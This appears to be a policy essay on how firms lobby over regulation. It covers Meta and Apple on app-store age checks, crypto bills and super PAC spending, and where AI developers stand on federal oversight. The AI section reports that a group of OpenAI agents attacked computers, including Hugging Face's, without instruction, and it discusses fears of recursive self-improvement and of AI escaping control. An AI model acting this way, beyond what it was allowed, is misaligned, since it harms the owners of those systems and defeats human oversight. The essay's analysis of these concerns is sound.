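Both sides have worked through other organizations. Three people familiar with the funding told Bloomberg that Meta was helping to pay for the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups that promotes app-store checks. Meta acknowledged working with the alliance but didn't directly answer questions about money. The Bloomberg report, carried by Insurance Journal, also describes advertisements in which the App Association, an Apple-backed group, linked the bills to pornography companies. The adult industry's main lobby said it wasn't pushing for the bills. The App Association (2026) announced another six-figure campaign in March, arguing that the federal bill would force small developers to collect sensitive data about children's ages.

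The dispute also strained the trade associations. In 2024, Meta left Chamber of Progress, whose members include Apple and Google. In April 2025, it started a rival lobbying coalition with Spotify and the dating company Match (Birnbaum 2025, *Meta, app makers launch Washington lobby to fight Apple and Google*). Meta stayed in NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), so its dues helped fund two groups that were fighting the kind of laws it wanted.

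Apple, in turn, has backed regulation that would burden Meta. In 2025 Apple, which runs no large social network, endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a Senate bill that would require platforms such as Instagram to take reasonable care to prevent harms like eating disorders. Snap had endorsed the bill in 2024, and its support is more informative than Apple's because the bill would also restrict Snap's own product.

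#### The laws so far

Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed app-store laws in 2025. Texas requires stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must state which age groups their apps suit.

After CCIA and a student group sued, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law in December 2025, likening it to making every bookstore check ages at the door. The Fifth Circuit appeals court let Texas enforce it from late May 2026, and on July 6 the Supreme Court declined to intervene (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). In its order in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit treated a download as a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. Texas therefore needed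 to show only a reasonable fit between the law and its goal of protecting children, not that it had chosen the least restrictive method. These rulings decided only whether Texas could enforce the law during the appeal. In *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, law professor Goldman objects that the court first lifted the block without explaining why.

A House committee approved a similar federal bill 26 to 23 in March 2026. One Democrat called the session a ["Meta markup"](Tech Policy Press).

 

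Republicans left out the Parents Over Platforms Act, a bipartisan alternative the App Association preferred, after talks with Democrats collapsed, according to Mortimer (2026) in *PPI Statement on the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Kids' Online Safety*.

In June the full House passed a wider package on children's safety by 267 votes to 117, but it lacked the duty of care that many senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August a Senate committee approved a bill with that duty. As of September, the two chambers still had to reconcile their approaches.

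The states got further with Meta by suing. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to end their lawsuits. For ten years it must verify ages on Facebook and Instagram itself, set a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers and offer young users a feed that isn't personalized. Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026) points out that the settlement requires more on age checks than either chamber's bill, but binds no other company. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026), Meta will pay the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions. The states therefore have a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

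#### Whether the split helped

Participants disagree about how the companies' quarrel affected legislation. Joel Thayer, who supports app-store checks, told Bloomberg that bills fail when the large technology companies act together and that "good things start happening" when they split. Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, said most legislators don't want to intervene in a squabble between giant companies.

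The states' record supports Thayer, at least on whether laws get passed. Besides the three app-store laws, at least eight states had passed laws since 2024 requiring social media platforms to check ages, though Meta preferred to put that duty elsewhere. Each side gave legislators arguments for regulating the other, and some states considered bills that would bind both. But public anger and the lawsuits also pushed toward regulation, and the split between the companies hadn't led to a federal law by late 2026.

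### When another layer is the right place

In Kennard's two-firm model, a company compares a rule with no rule. Meta had reason to expect that lawmakers would make somebody check ages, so it was comparing a rule that bound itself with one that bound Apple. If checking ages would cost either company $100 million, each would gain by spending anything less than that to make the other do it, even if neither could win customers from the other. Both could spend the money on advertisements about protecting children. A company can therefore support one safety rule for its industry while resisting those that would bind it, as Meta resists most state regulation of frontier AI.

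The proposal may be sound despite this motive. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For age checks, that may well be the app stores, because a teenager with 30 apps would need one check instead of 30, and Apple and Google already run family accounts that let parents approve purchases.

A check at the store, though, doesn't cover a child who opens Instagram in a web browser or borrows an adult's phone. It may also send the child's age range to all 30 apps, including some that have no use for it. Separate checks by each app would avoid this sharing, but more companies would then handle IDs or face scans, so both sides have a valid privacy argument.

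An app store has much less control over what happens after the download. Meta chooses the next video in a teenager's Instagram feed, sends notifications at night and decides which adults can message a child. The store may be the right place to identify which users are children, but the platform should be responsible for how its product treats them. A law that moves age checks to the store does harm if lawmakers accept it as a substitute for regulating the platform.

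A supporting firm's other lobbying can show whether it wants such a substitute. In June 2026, Reuters' *Meta lobbies Congress for protection from child-harm lawsuits* reported that Meta had sought legal immunity from claims that its products harmed children. Any company facing thousands of lawsuits might want that, whatever it believed about app stores. Still, immunity would have reduced the pressure on Meta to make its products safer while it was asking Apple and Google to do more.

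California instead split the work between operating systems and app developers. Google opposed the state's app-store bill in July 2025, when a committee was about to remove its parental-consent requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Opposes California App-store Age-check* (2025). Google and Meta both supported the final version, which the governor signed that October. From 2027, a phone's operating system must ask for the user's age at setup and pass an age range to apps. Developers can then no longer claim not to know that a user is a child. The companies found this easier to accept partly because nobody has to verify the age entered.

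## One firm's objection stalls a bill: crypto

Unlike Meta and Apple, which each wanted Congress to regulate the other, most crypto companies wanted a federal law that would regulate all of them and be written to suit their industry. But they disagreed on the details, and in January 2026 a Senate committee postponed a vote on the bill hours after one company, Coinbase, withdrew its support.

### The products and their risks

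Crypto assets are tokens that people own and trade through a shared digital ledger called a blockchain. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar, normally by holding a reserve of cash or government debt. An exchange, such as Coinbase or Kraken, is a company that lets customers trade tokens and usually stores their tokens. Decentralized finance, or DeFi, is blockchain software that lets people trade with or lend to each other without a company holding their assets.

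An exchange can lose or steal its customers' assets. A stablecoin can suffer a run, in which holders all ask for their dollars at once and the reserve doesn't have enough to repay them. In March 2023 Circle's stablecoin, USDC, briefly fell below 90 cents because $3.3 billion of its reserve was in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. DeFi software may have no operator who can check users for money laundering or compensate them after a theft.

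American law left it unclear which agency should handle these risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investments such as stocks, while the smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) mainly regulates futures and similar contracts. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that the SEC policed crypto aggressively under President Biden, then changed course under President Trump. The industry wanted a law that the next president couldn't reverse alone.

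### FTX and the DeFi developers

In August 2022 the leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee, Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, proposed to put crypto exchanges under the CFTC. Their Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act would have made exchanges register, keep customers' assets separate from their own and disclose conflicts of interest. Its best-known supporter in the industry was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange FTX and had publicly given about $40 million to that year's election campaigns.

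DeFi developers and investors attacked the bill because they feared its definition of a trading platform would cover software that no company runs. Such software can't register or file reports, so a duty to register could amount to a ban. In October Bankman-Fried worsened the dispute by publishing proposed standards under which websites that help Americans trade through DeFi might need a license.

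FTX had a commercial reason to want such a rule. It competed with DeFi for traders, and it already owned LedgerX, a derivatives exchange with a CFTC license. A requirement that FTX could meet and DeFi couldn't would have raised its rivals' costs.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. It owed customers about $8 billion, much of which it had secretly lent to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The bill never reached a committee vote. DeFi firms' opposition may have slowed it, but the bill was only three months old when FTX's collapse discredited its main supporter.

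Yet the bill would have outlawed much of what FTX did. LedgerX, which had to keep customers' money separate under CFTC rules, stayed solvent. The bill might not have protected most of FTX's customers, because the main exchange was in the Bahamas and officially closed to Americans. Still, Bankman-Fried's dishonesty was a poor reason to oppose a rule that barred exchanges from using customers' money.

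### A stablecoin law that suited one issuer better

Congress passed a narrower law first. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on July 18, 2025, sets rules for how stablecoin issuers hold reserves, redeem coins and prevent money laundering (Brett, 2026). Issuers must back every coin with a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets.

The two largest stablecoin issuers faced very different costs. Circle is American and already kept its reserve in cash and short-term government debt. Tether, whose stablecoin was more than twice as large, is based in El Salvador and also held bitcoin, gold and loans. In 2021 it paid $41 million to settle CFTC charges that it had misled customers about its reserve. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, argued that anyone who sells a dollar stablecoin in the United States should have to register there. Tether's chief executive, Paolo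 Ardoino, accused competitors of using politics to try to kill his company.

The two companies differed mainly over foreign issuers. Neither fought the whole bill, so the dispute was milder than the one over Waxman-Markey. The final Act admits foreign issuers if they register with an American bank regulator and the Treasury judges their home country's rules comparable. Tether said it would comply, and in January 2026 it launched a separate stablecoin for the American market.

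Party politics caused the bill more trouble. It failed its first Senate vote in May 2025 by 48 to 49. According to Roll Call's *Senate stablecoin bill trips on cloture vote* (2025), Democrats thought the latest draft was too weak and objected that it did not address the Trump family's stablecoin business. After more changes, the bill passed the Senate in June with the support of 18 Democrats. The Senate Periodical Press Gallery recorded the vote as 68 to 30.

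The next dispute arose because the Act bars stablecoin issuers from paying interest to holders but doesn't stop exchanges from doing so. DL News' *Clarity Act odds surge on stablecoin compromise, Coinbase support* attributes the ban to banks' fear of losing customers. Under an agreement described in the Consumer Federation of America's *CLARITY Act Section 404* (2026), the exchange Coinbase receives half of the profits from the interest on the reserve behind Circle's stablecoin, USDC. If that reserve earns 4 percent, $10,000 in USDC generates $400 a year, and Coinbase can pay the customer out of its share.

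### Coinbase withdraws

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act) would divide oversight of crypto between the two agencies and give most of it to the smaller one, the CFTC. NPR reports that critics saw this as a way to escape scrutiny, which industry executives denied. The House passed the bill 294 to 134 in July 2025, with 78 Democrats in favor, according to the crypto investment firm Galaxy (2026).

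By then the banks were demanding that Congress close the gap in the GENIUS Act. On January 12, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee released a draft that barred exchanges from paying interest "solely in connection with the holding of a payment stablecoin", as quoted by Mondaq. The draft still allowed many rewards for using an account. Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Angela Alsobrooks, a Democrat, then proposed an amendment to restrict those rewards further.

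This was a serious threat to Coinbase. Stablecoins brought in $355 million in the third quarter of 2025, nearly a fifth of the company's revenue (Schwartz, *Why Coinbase split with Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto industry*, 2026). On January 14, the day before the committee was due to vote, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that "we'd rather have no bill than a bad bill" (Bloomberg Government, *Armstrong Pulls Support for Crypto Market-Structure Bill*, 2026). He also objected to the bill's treatment of DeFi and of tokenized stocks, which are shares that trade on a blockchain. That night, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, postponed the vote.

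Much of the industry kept supporting the bill. Bitcoin Magazine names Circle, Kraken and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz among its supporters. They had less to lose from the clause on interest than Coinbase, which would have borne most of the cost of a deal with the banks. The GENIUS Act already barred Circle from paying interest, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in many kinds of crypto business that stood to gain from the rest of the bill.

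### Why one company could stall the bill

Armstrong probably did not freeze the bill single-handedly, although DL News credits him with doing so. The Block's *Sweeping crypto legislation hits major snag as Senate Banking Committee postpones markup* reports that at least one senator had already told reporters he couldn't vote for it. Cody Carbone, head of the trade association Digital Chamber, told Schwartz that the committee may have postponed the session because it feared it lacked the votes. Republicans held 13 of the 24 seats. If one had defected and no Democrat had crossed over, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed. Coinbase's withdrawal mattered because Republicans had so few votes to spare.

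The objection also mattered because the bill existed largely for the industry's benefit. Reynolds and Lorillard couldn't stop the 2009 tobacco law because health groups wanted it, but no comparable group outside the crypto industry was pressing for the CLARITY Act. When the largest American exchange called the draft worse than no law, hesitant senators had little reason to risk supporting it.

Coinbase's threat was believable because the company could keep operating without a new law. The SEC had dropped a lawsuit against it in February 2025, and Trump's appointees ran both agencies. A company that expected hostile regulators would have had much more to lose from delay. Patrick Witt, Trump's crypto adviser, made this point when he warned the industry that it would hate a future Democratic version of the bill even more.

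### What changed in the text

Tillis and Alsobrooks released a compromise on interest on May 1, and Armstrong urged the committee to "mark it up". The committee published its new draft on May 12. Galaxy compares it with the January version:

| Subject | January draft | May draft |
|---|---|---|
| Banned payments | Interest paid solely for holding a stablecoin | Also any payment equivalent to interest on a bank deposit |
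| Permitted rewards | A broad range tied to activity | Rewards for genuine activity, which may depend on how much a customer holds and for how long |
| Penalty for banned payments | None | $5 million per violation |
| DeFi | A three-part test for which trading software regulators can reach | The same test, but processing transactions or running the network's computers doesn't count on its own |
| Tokenized assets | Joint SEC and CFTC framework for securities and other assets | SEC rules for securities only, with freedom to adapt existing requirements |

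Coinbase thus endorsed a stricter ban than the one in the draft it had rejected. In return, the new text made clear that exchanges could base rewards on a customer's balance. Paying a customer a flat 4 percent for leaving $10,000 in an account would be illegal, but a reward for making payments might be legal even if it grew with the balance. Regulators would have to decide when such a reward amounted to interest.

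The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) concluded that the banks got what they wanted most. But the Consumer Federation of America called the crypto industry "the undisputed victor", because exchanges could lend out customers' stablecoins and pass on the returns. The federation also thought the new rules would probably stop Coinbase from paying rewards out of its share of Circle's interest. Coinbase may therefore still be able to pay rewards, but without the simplest way to fund them.

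The changes on DeFi and tokenized stocks mostly eased the bill's demands on the industry. Coinbase had raised both subjects in January, but other crypto firms and law enforcement agencies were also negotiating, so the new wording is weak evidence of Coinbase's own influence.

Banking associations rejected the compromise in a letter to the committee, warning of lost deposits and less lending (published by the Financial Services Forum, 2026). Galaxy cites a White House estimate that even a complete ban on stablecoin interest would increase bank lending by only $2.1 billion, or 0.02 percent. Even if the national effect is small, losses could be larger at community banks, which the Consumer Federation of America says make about 60 percent of small business loans.

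### The bill fails anyway

The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill on May 14 by 15 votes to 9. By then the hardest dispute was over the president's involvement in crypto. Democrats wanted to stop senior officials from profiting from crypto, and critics said Trump had made $1.4 billion from it the year before. CryptoSlate's *CLARITY Act momentum slows to a crawl* reports that negotiators had weakened the ethics language by January and removed it by May. Republicans offered new ethics language in July, but White objected in *Issue 107*, a newsletter critical of the industry, that it would expire when Trump left office.

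On September 15, a Senate motion to take up the bill failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). No Democrat voted for it. Kirsten Gillibrand, one of the industry's closest Democratic allies, privately urged colleagues to advance the bill hours before she voted against it, according to Sledge's *Crypto Darling Gillibrand's 11th-Hour Flip-Flop Helps Block Trump Crypto Bill* (2026).

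Four Republicans also voted no. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, reports that three of them were worried about lending by community banks and that Tillis changed his vote for procedural reasons. The quarrel over interest therefore still lost the bill some support, but even with all four of their votes it would have had only 53.

Coinbase was supporting the bill again long before the defeat, so its January objection doesn't directly explain the result. The objection may have contributed by delaying the bill nearly four months. The floor vote came during an election campaign, and Fortune (2026) reported that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had already told his party to focus on Trump and corruption. But an earlier vote would have run into the same problem. In late January the Agriculture Committee approved its own part of the bill without Democratic votes, after an ethics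 amendment had failed along party lines.

According to *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (Daodu, 2026), the bill will expire on January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins. Democrats will then control both houses and can decide whether to start again.

### One campaign fund for both sides

Coinbase and a16z disagreed about the bill but funded the same super PAC, Fairshake. Two weeks after they split over the bill, Fairshake announced that its network had $193 million for the 2026 elections. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly $75 million of this was new money from Coinbase, a16z and the payments company Ripple. The same three companies had supplied most of its funds in 2024.

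A Congress friendlier to crypto would help all three companies, no matter which of them won a dispute over one clause. A joint fund is less useful for settling such a dispute, because it would spend one donor's money against that donor's own position. So the companies could lobby separately on the bill's text and still pool their money to help elect the legislators who would vote on it.

Fairshake has one affiliate that backs Republicans, Defend American Jobs, and one that backs Democrats, Protect Progress. In 2024 the crypto industry spent more than $130 million on congressional races, according to The American Prospect (2026). About $40 million of that went to defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and criticized crypto.

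The advertisements rarely mentioned crypto. In California's Senate primary that year, Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, mostly on advertisements that accused her of taking corporate money. Few voters choose a senator based on token regulation, and many distrust the industry, so an advertisement about crypto might have helped the candidate Fairshake opposed. Politicians could still learn from public filings who had paid for the advertisements.

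The expensive races were also a warning to other politicians. About 33 Senate seats are up in a normal election, and spending $40 million on each would cost $1.3 billion. Spending $40 million on one seat shows every senator how much the industry might spend against an opponent. The warning can work even if the money didn't decide the race. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by 11, so he might well have lost anyway. The AI super PAC Leading the Future has copied the approach, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026).

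### Why the win rate misleads

After the November 2026 elections, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. White's totals, 84 wins in 92 races, give almost the same overall rate as Fairshake's.

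A fund can raise its win rate without changing any election result. If Fairshake had spent another $1 million, giving $10,000 of support to each of 100 more candidates who were certain to win, its rate by White's count would have risen from 91 to 96 percent.

About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates. It lost three of the four competitive general election races it entered. One was in Ohio, where Brown won the state's other Senate seat even though the industry spent $64 million to keep him out. Fortune (2026) reported that Fairshake had already spent more than $10 million in Illinois and failed to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic nomination for the Senate.

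Winning 10 of 18 competitive races doesn't prove that Fairshake's spending was useless, because it may have improved the chances of some candidates who were behind. Measuring its effect would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without the money, which neither the 92 percent nor White's figures show.

The losses probably made Fairshake less able to frighten legislators. It had already failed its biggest test in September, when Jon Ossoff, a Democrat running for re-election in closely divided Georgia, voted against the CLARITY Act despite the industry's threats. Crypto companies had also given $56.2 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*. Their alliance with Trump had brought them friendly regulators, but his own crypto profits made it harder for Democrats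 to vote with the industry.

### What consumers got

The GENIUS Act was a success for the industry that should also protect consumers. Its reserve rules address the danger of a run and require more changes from Tether than from Circle, which already followed similar practices. Stablecoins still lack the federal insurance that covers bank deposits. The Act takes full effect by January 2027, so nobody can yet tell whether it has reduced losses.

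The CLARITY Act's defeat was a clear failure for the industry, but its effect on consumers depends on what replaces the bill. Ryan VanGrack, Coinbase's vice chair, argued before the vote that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight. FTX's failure showed how dangerous that can be for customers. The bill's critics replied that it would have made lenient rules permanent. Consumers may gain from the delay if a later Congress passes a stronger law, but they may lose far more if another large exchange fails first.

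Coinbase's objection led to a stricter ban on interest in the draft bill, with penalties for breaking it. According to *Prohibiting Interest and Yield on Stablecoin Balances, Sec. 404* (2026), a July summary from Senator Lummis's office, the draft would also have barred exchanges from marketing stablecoins as federally insured. None of this became law. The gap in the GENIUS Act remains, so Coinbase can pay rewards on stablecoin balances, as it could before it withdrew its support.

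## Where the AI companies stand and what divides them

Most crypto companies wanted a federal law but disagreed about its details. The large AI companies also say they want the federal government to have some role, but they disagree about whether it should be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

### What the companies have asked for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of the five most vocal large developers. Since then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed letting the government block training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

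| Company | May government block a release or training run? | Must developers undergo independent audits? | May states legislate? | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, both | Yes, with safeguards such as assigning auditors at random | Yes, in most areas | Keeps its own closed; would test any model above a computing threshold |
| OpenAI | Wants a stronger federal testing center, but its agenda doesn't address whether the center could halt a release | Yes, under every state law | Yes, as a bridge to a national standard | Keeps its best models closed but has released some weights |
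| Google | Not at its discretion; developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body | Yes, every year | No explicit position on preemption | Joined a July 2026 statement endorsing them |
| Microsoft (2023 plan) | Yes, through licenses for models and for the data centers that train them | Only as part of licensing | Its president has criticized the current patchwork | Acknowledges a tension between security and openness |
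| Meta | No; it would instead share partly trained models with the government | Not mentioned | Resists most state regulation of frontier AI | Released its Llama models, but said in 2025 that it would be more selective |

Google's proposed body resembles FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, suggested that the industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on a regulator of that kind. Under Google's plan, auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company with an undemanding process could pass easily.

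OpenAI calls its approach to the states "reverse federalism". Under this approach, states would pass similar safety laws until Congress adopted a national standard. States would keep the lead on child safety, energy and education, while the federal government handled national security and highly technical reviews.

The other four firms have published less detailed plans, so their conduct is a better guide to their positions. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, signed only the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers in 2025. That December it sued California over a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that train AI models, also releases open-weight models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. The investment firm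 Andreessen Horowitz argues that the law should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how companies develop it, and that Congress should set any rules for models.

Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses and governments, signed the whole European code, while Meta refused to sign any of it. Size alone therefore doesn't determine which firms accept regulation. But Pielemeier and colleagues list Cohere among the competitors that have pushed back against the largest labs' recent calls for regulation.

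### From licensing to competition with China

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Microsoft published its licensing plan the same month. In June Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, responded by calling executives who wanted licenses the "bootleggers" of AI, a term he borrowed from Bruce Yandle. He argued that licenses would protect them from start-ups and open-weight competitors.

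By 2025 OpenAI was asking for much less regulation. In May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. In March OpenAI and Google had both sent the White House advice that stressed foreign competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Both companies also asked for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic took the other side that summer, when Amodei publicly fought a proposal to block state AI regulation with no federal law to replace it.

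The change fits Hacker and Pierson's account of how firms adjust their demands. In 2023 many people expected Congress to act, so a company had reason to propose rules it could accept. President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI soon after he took office in 2025, which made having no rules a realistic outcome again. Competition had also intensified, so the companies may sincerely have changed their minds about how harmful delay would be.

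Abiri disputes the argument from competition, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that gives up safeguards for speed gets only a brief advantage. But the same figures can support the opposite conclusion, since a short delay can erase a small lead.

Until 2026, Anthropic's requests were modest, and it mostly supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. Amodei (2026) explained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that this had "felt like all that was possible". He now wanted mandatory outside testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Asia Insurance Post quotes him comparing AI to airplanes, whose release the government can block if they fail technical tests. According to Axios'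 *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), his request went further than an executive order on AI that Trump had already issued.

### The call to slow down

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since about the start of summer. His second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers without being instructed to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

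His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

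Amodei was not asking companies to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

His competitors answered the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. In a post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*, Altman agreed that companies should pace frontier AI development and promised to give evaluators employee-like access too.

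The timing gives some reason for caution about the companies' motives. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were pressing to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have seen no other way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. They may therefore have been trying to get a moderate rule instead of a severe one, as coal-burning utilities were when they supported cap-and-trade. But Anthropic had asked in June for a power to block releases, and a severe federal rule was hardly certain in September. Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

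### The White House accord

Trump invited promises from the companies rather than proposing a law. On September 29, six of them signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The executives at the White House included Amodei, Musk, Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*, 2026).

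The accord brought Meta closer to the other companies on auditing. Meta's policy statement doesn't mention outside audits, but Zuckerberg said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Until it does, nobody can penalize a company for breaking its promises. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei credited the accord with encouraging steps like embedded evaluators across the industry, but concluded two months later that voluntary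 action wasn't enough.

### The statements of November 30

By then Democrats had won control of the next Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders had joined calls for a bill, though they would still face a skeptical president. On November 30 Amodei outlined what it should contain:

- risk assessments
- testing and audits
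- evaluators inside the companies
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
- broader powers to control the pace of development

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the government could also block a release or a training run.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They wanted limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and they wanted companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, says the proposals differ in whether they limit how fast AI improves or how much smarter than people it may become. Under a speed limit, a model could still become superhuman eventually, but a capability limit would hold it back however slowly it improved.

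OpenAI suggested tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of 8, and lower numbers mean better predictions. Perplexity is hard to game with a few impressive answers, but somebody still has to decide which score is too dangerous. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, therefore calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI's limits could also rise as safety techniques improved. This is sensible if outsiders judge the improvement, but limits that each company can raise on its own judgment mean little.

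Hassabis backed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The same week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the response to Amodei's plan outside Anthropic as chilly.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now all support some kind of outside audit. Anthropic and OpenAI also want industry-wide legal protection for whistleblowers, and both have accepted evaluators with employee-like access. The companies still disagree about who decides when a model is too dangerous. Anthropic would give that power to the government, Google prefers that developers certify their own models, and OpenAI has proposed thresholds without settling who would enforce them. Meta rejects any review before release. It argues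 that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month, and that officials would learn more by working with a model during training.

They also differ on foreign policy. Anthropic wants a treaty with China, modeled on Cold War arms control, to slow recursive self-improvement. It also wants to keep strict export controls on AI chips. Meta's proposals deal only with cooperation between the leading companies and the US government.

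### Executives, investors and employees

An executive's statement can go further than the company's policy. Hassabis said Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction, but Google's formal plan doesn't include the blocking power that Anthropic wants. Musk endorsed the same essay less than a year after his company sued California over a much milder law. Suleyman's remark showed that he wants regulation, but it didn't make clear whether Microsoft still supports the licenses it proposed in 2023.

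Even the two people at OpenAI who signed the November statement disagree. In a November 18 interview, Altman said he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). This is another reason not to treat Brockman's donations to Leading the Future as a sign of OpenAI's policy.

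Some employees want to go further than any of the companies has proposed. VandeHei and Allen report that many at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei writes that candidates often join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. When he asks these recruits to tell competitors why they joined, he says, the competitors become more interested in the practice.

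### What each firm has at stake

Each firm's stated reasons are compatible with its commercial interests, though the fit is closer for some than for others.

| Firm | Commercial interests | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells closed models, mainly to businesses; is preparing to sell shares to the public; recruits on its reputation for safety | AI is improving faster than people can learn to control it |
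| OpenAI | Sells closed models to consumers and businesses; faces lawsuits over users' deaths and scrutiny over its agents' attacks | People must stay in control, while competition prevents a concentration of power |
| Google | Can spread compliance costs over search, advertising and cloud computing; also owns part of Anthropic | Policy will decide the outcome of global competition |
| Microsoft | Rents out data centers that could qualify for licenses; owns part of OpenAI | Operators must be able to disengage a misbehaving system |
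| Meta | Earns its money from advertising and uses AI in its own apps; is trying to catch up with the leaders | Power should rest with individuals, and delay would help China |
| xAI | Has fewer customers than the leaders, so a slowdown that bound them might help it catch up | Musk has long warned that AI could escape human control |
| Nvidia | Sells more chips when many companies train and run models; loses sales to export controls | A patchwork of state laws would slow the industry |
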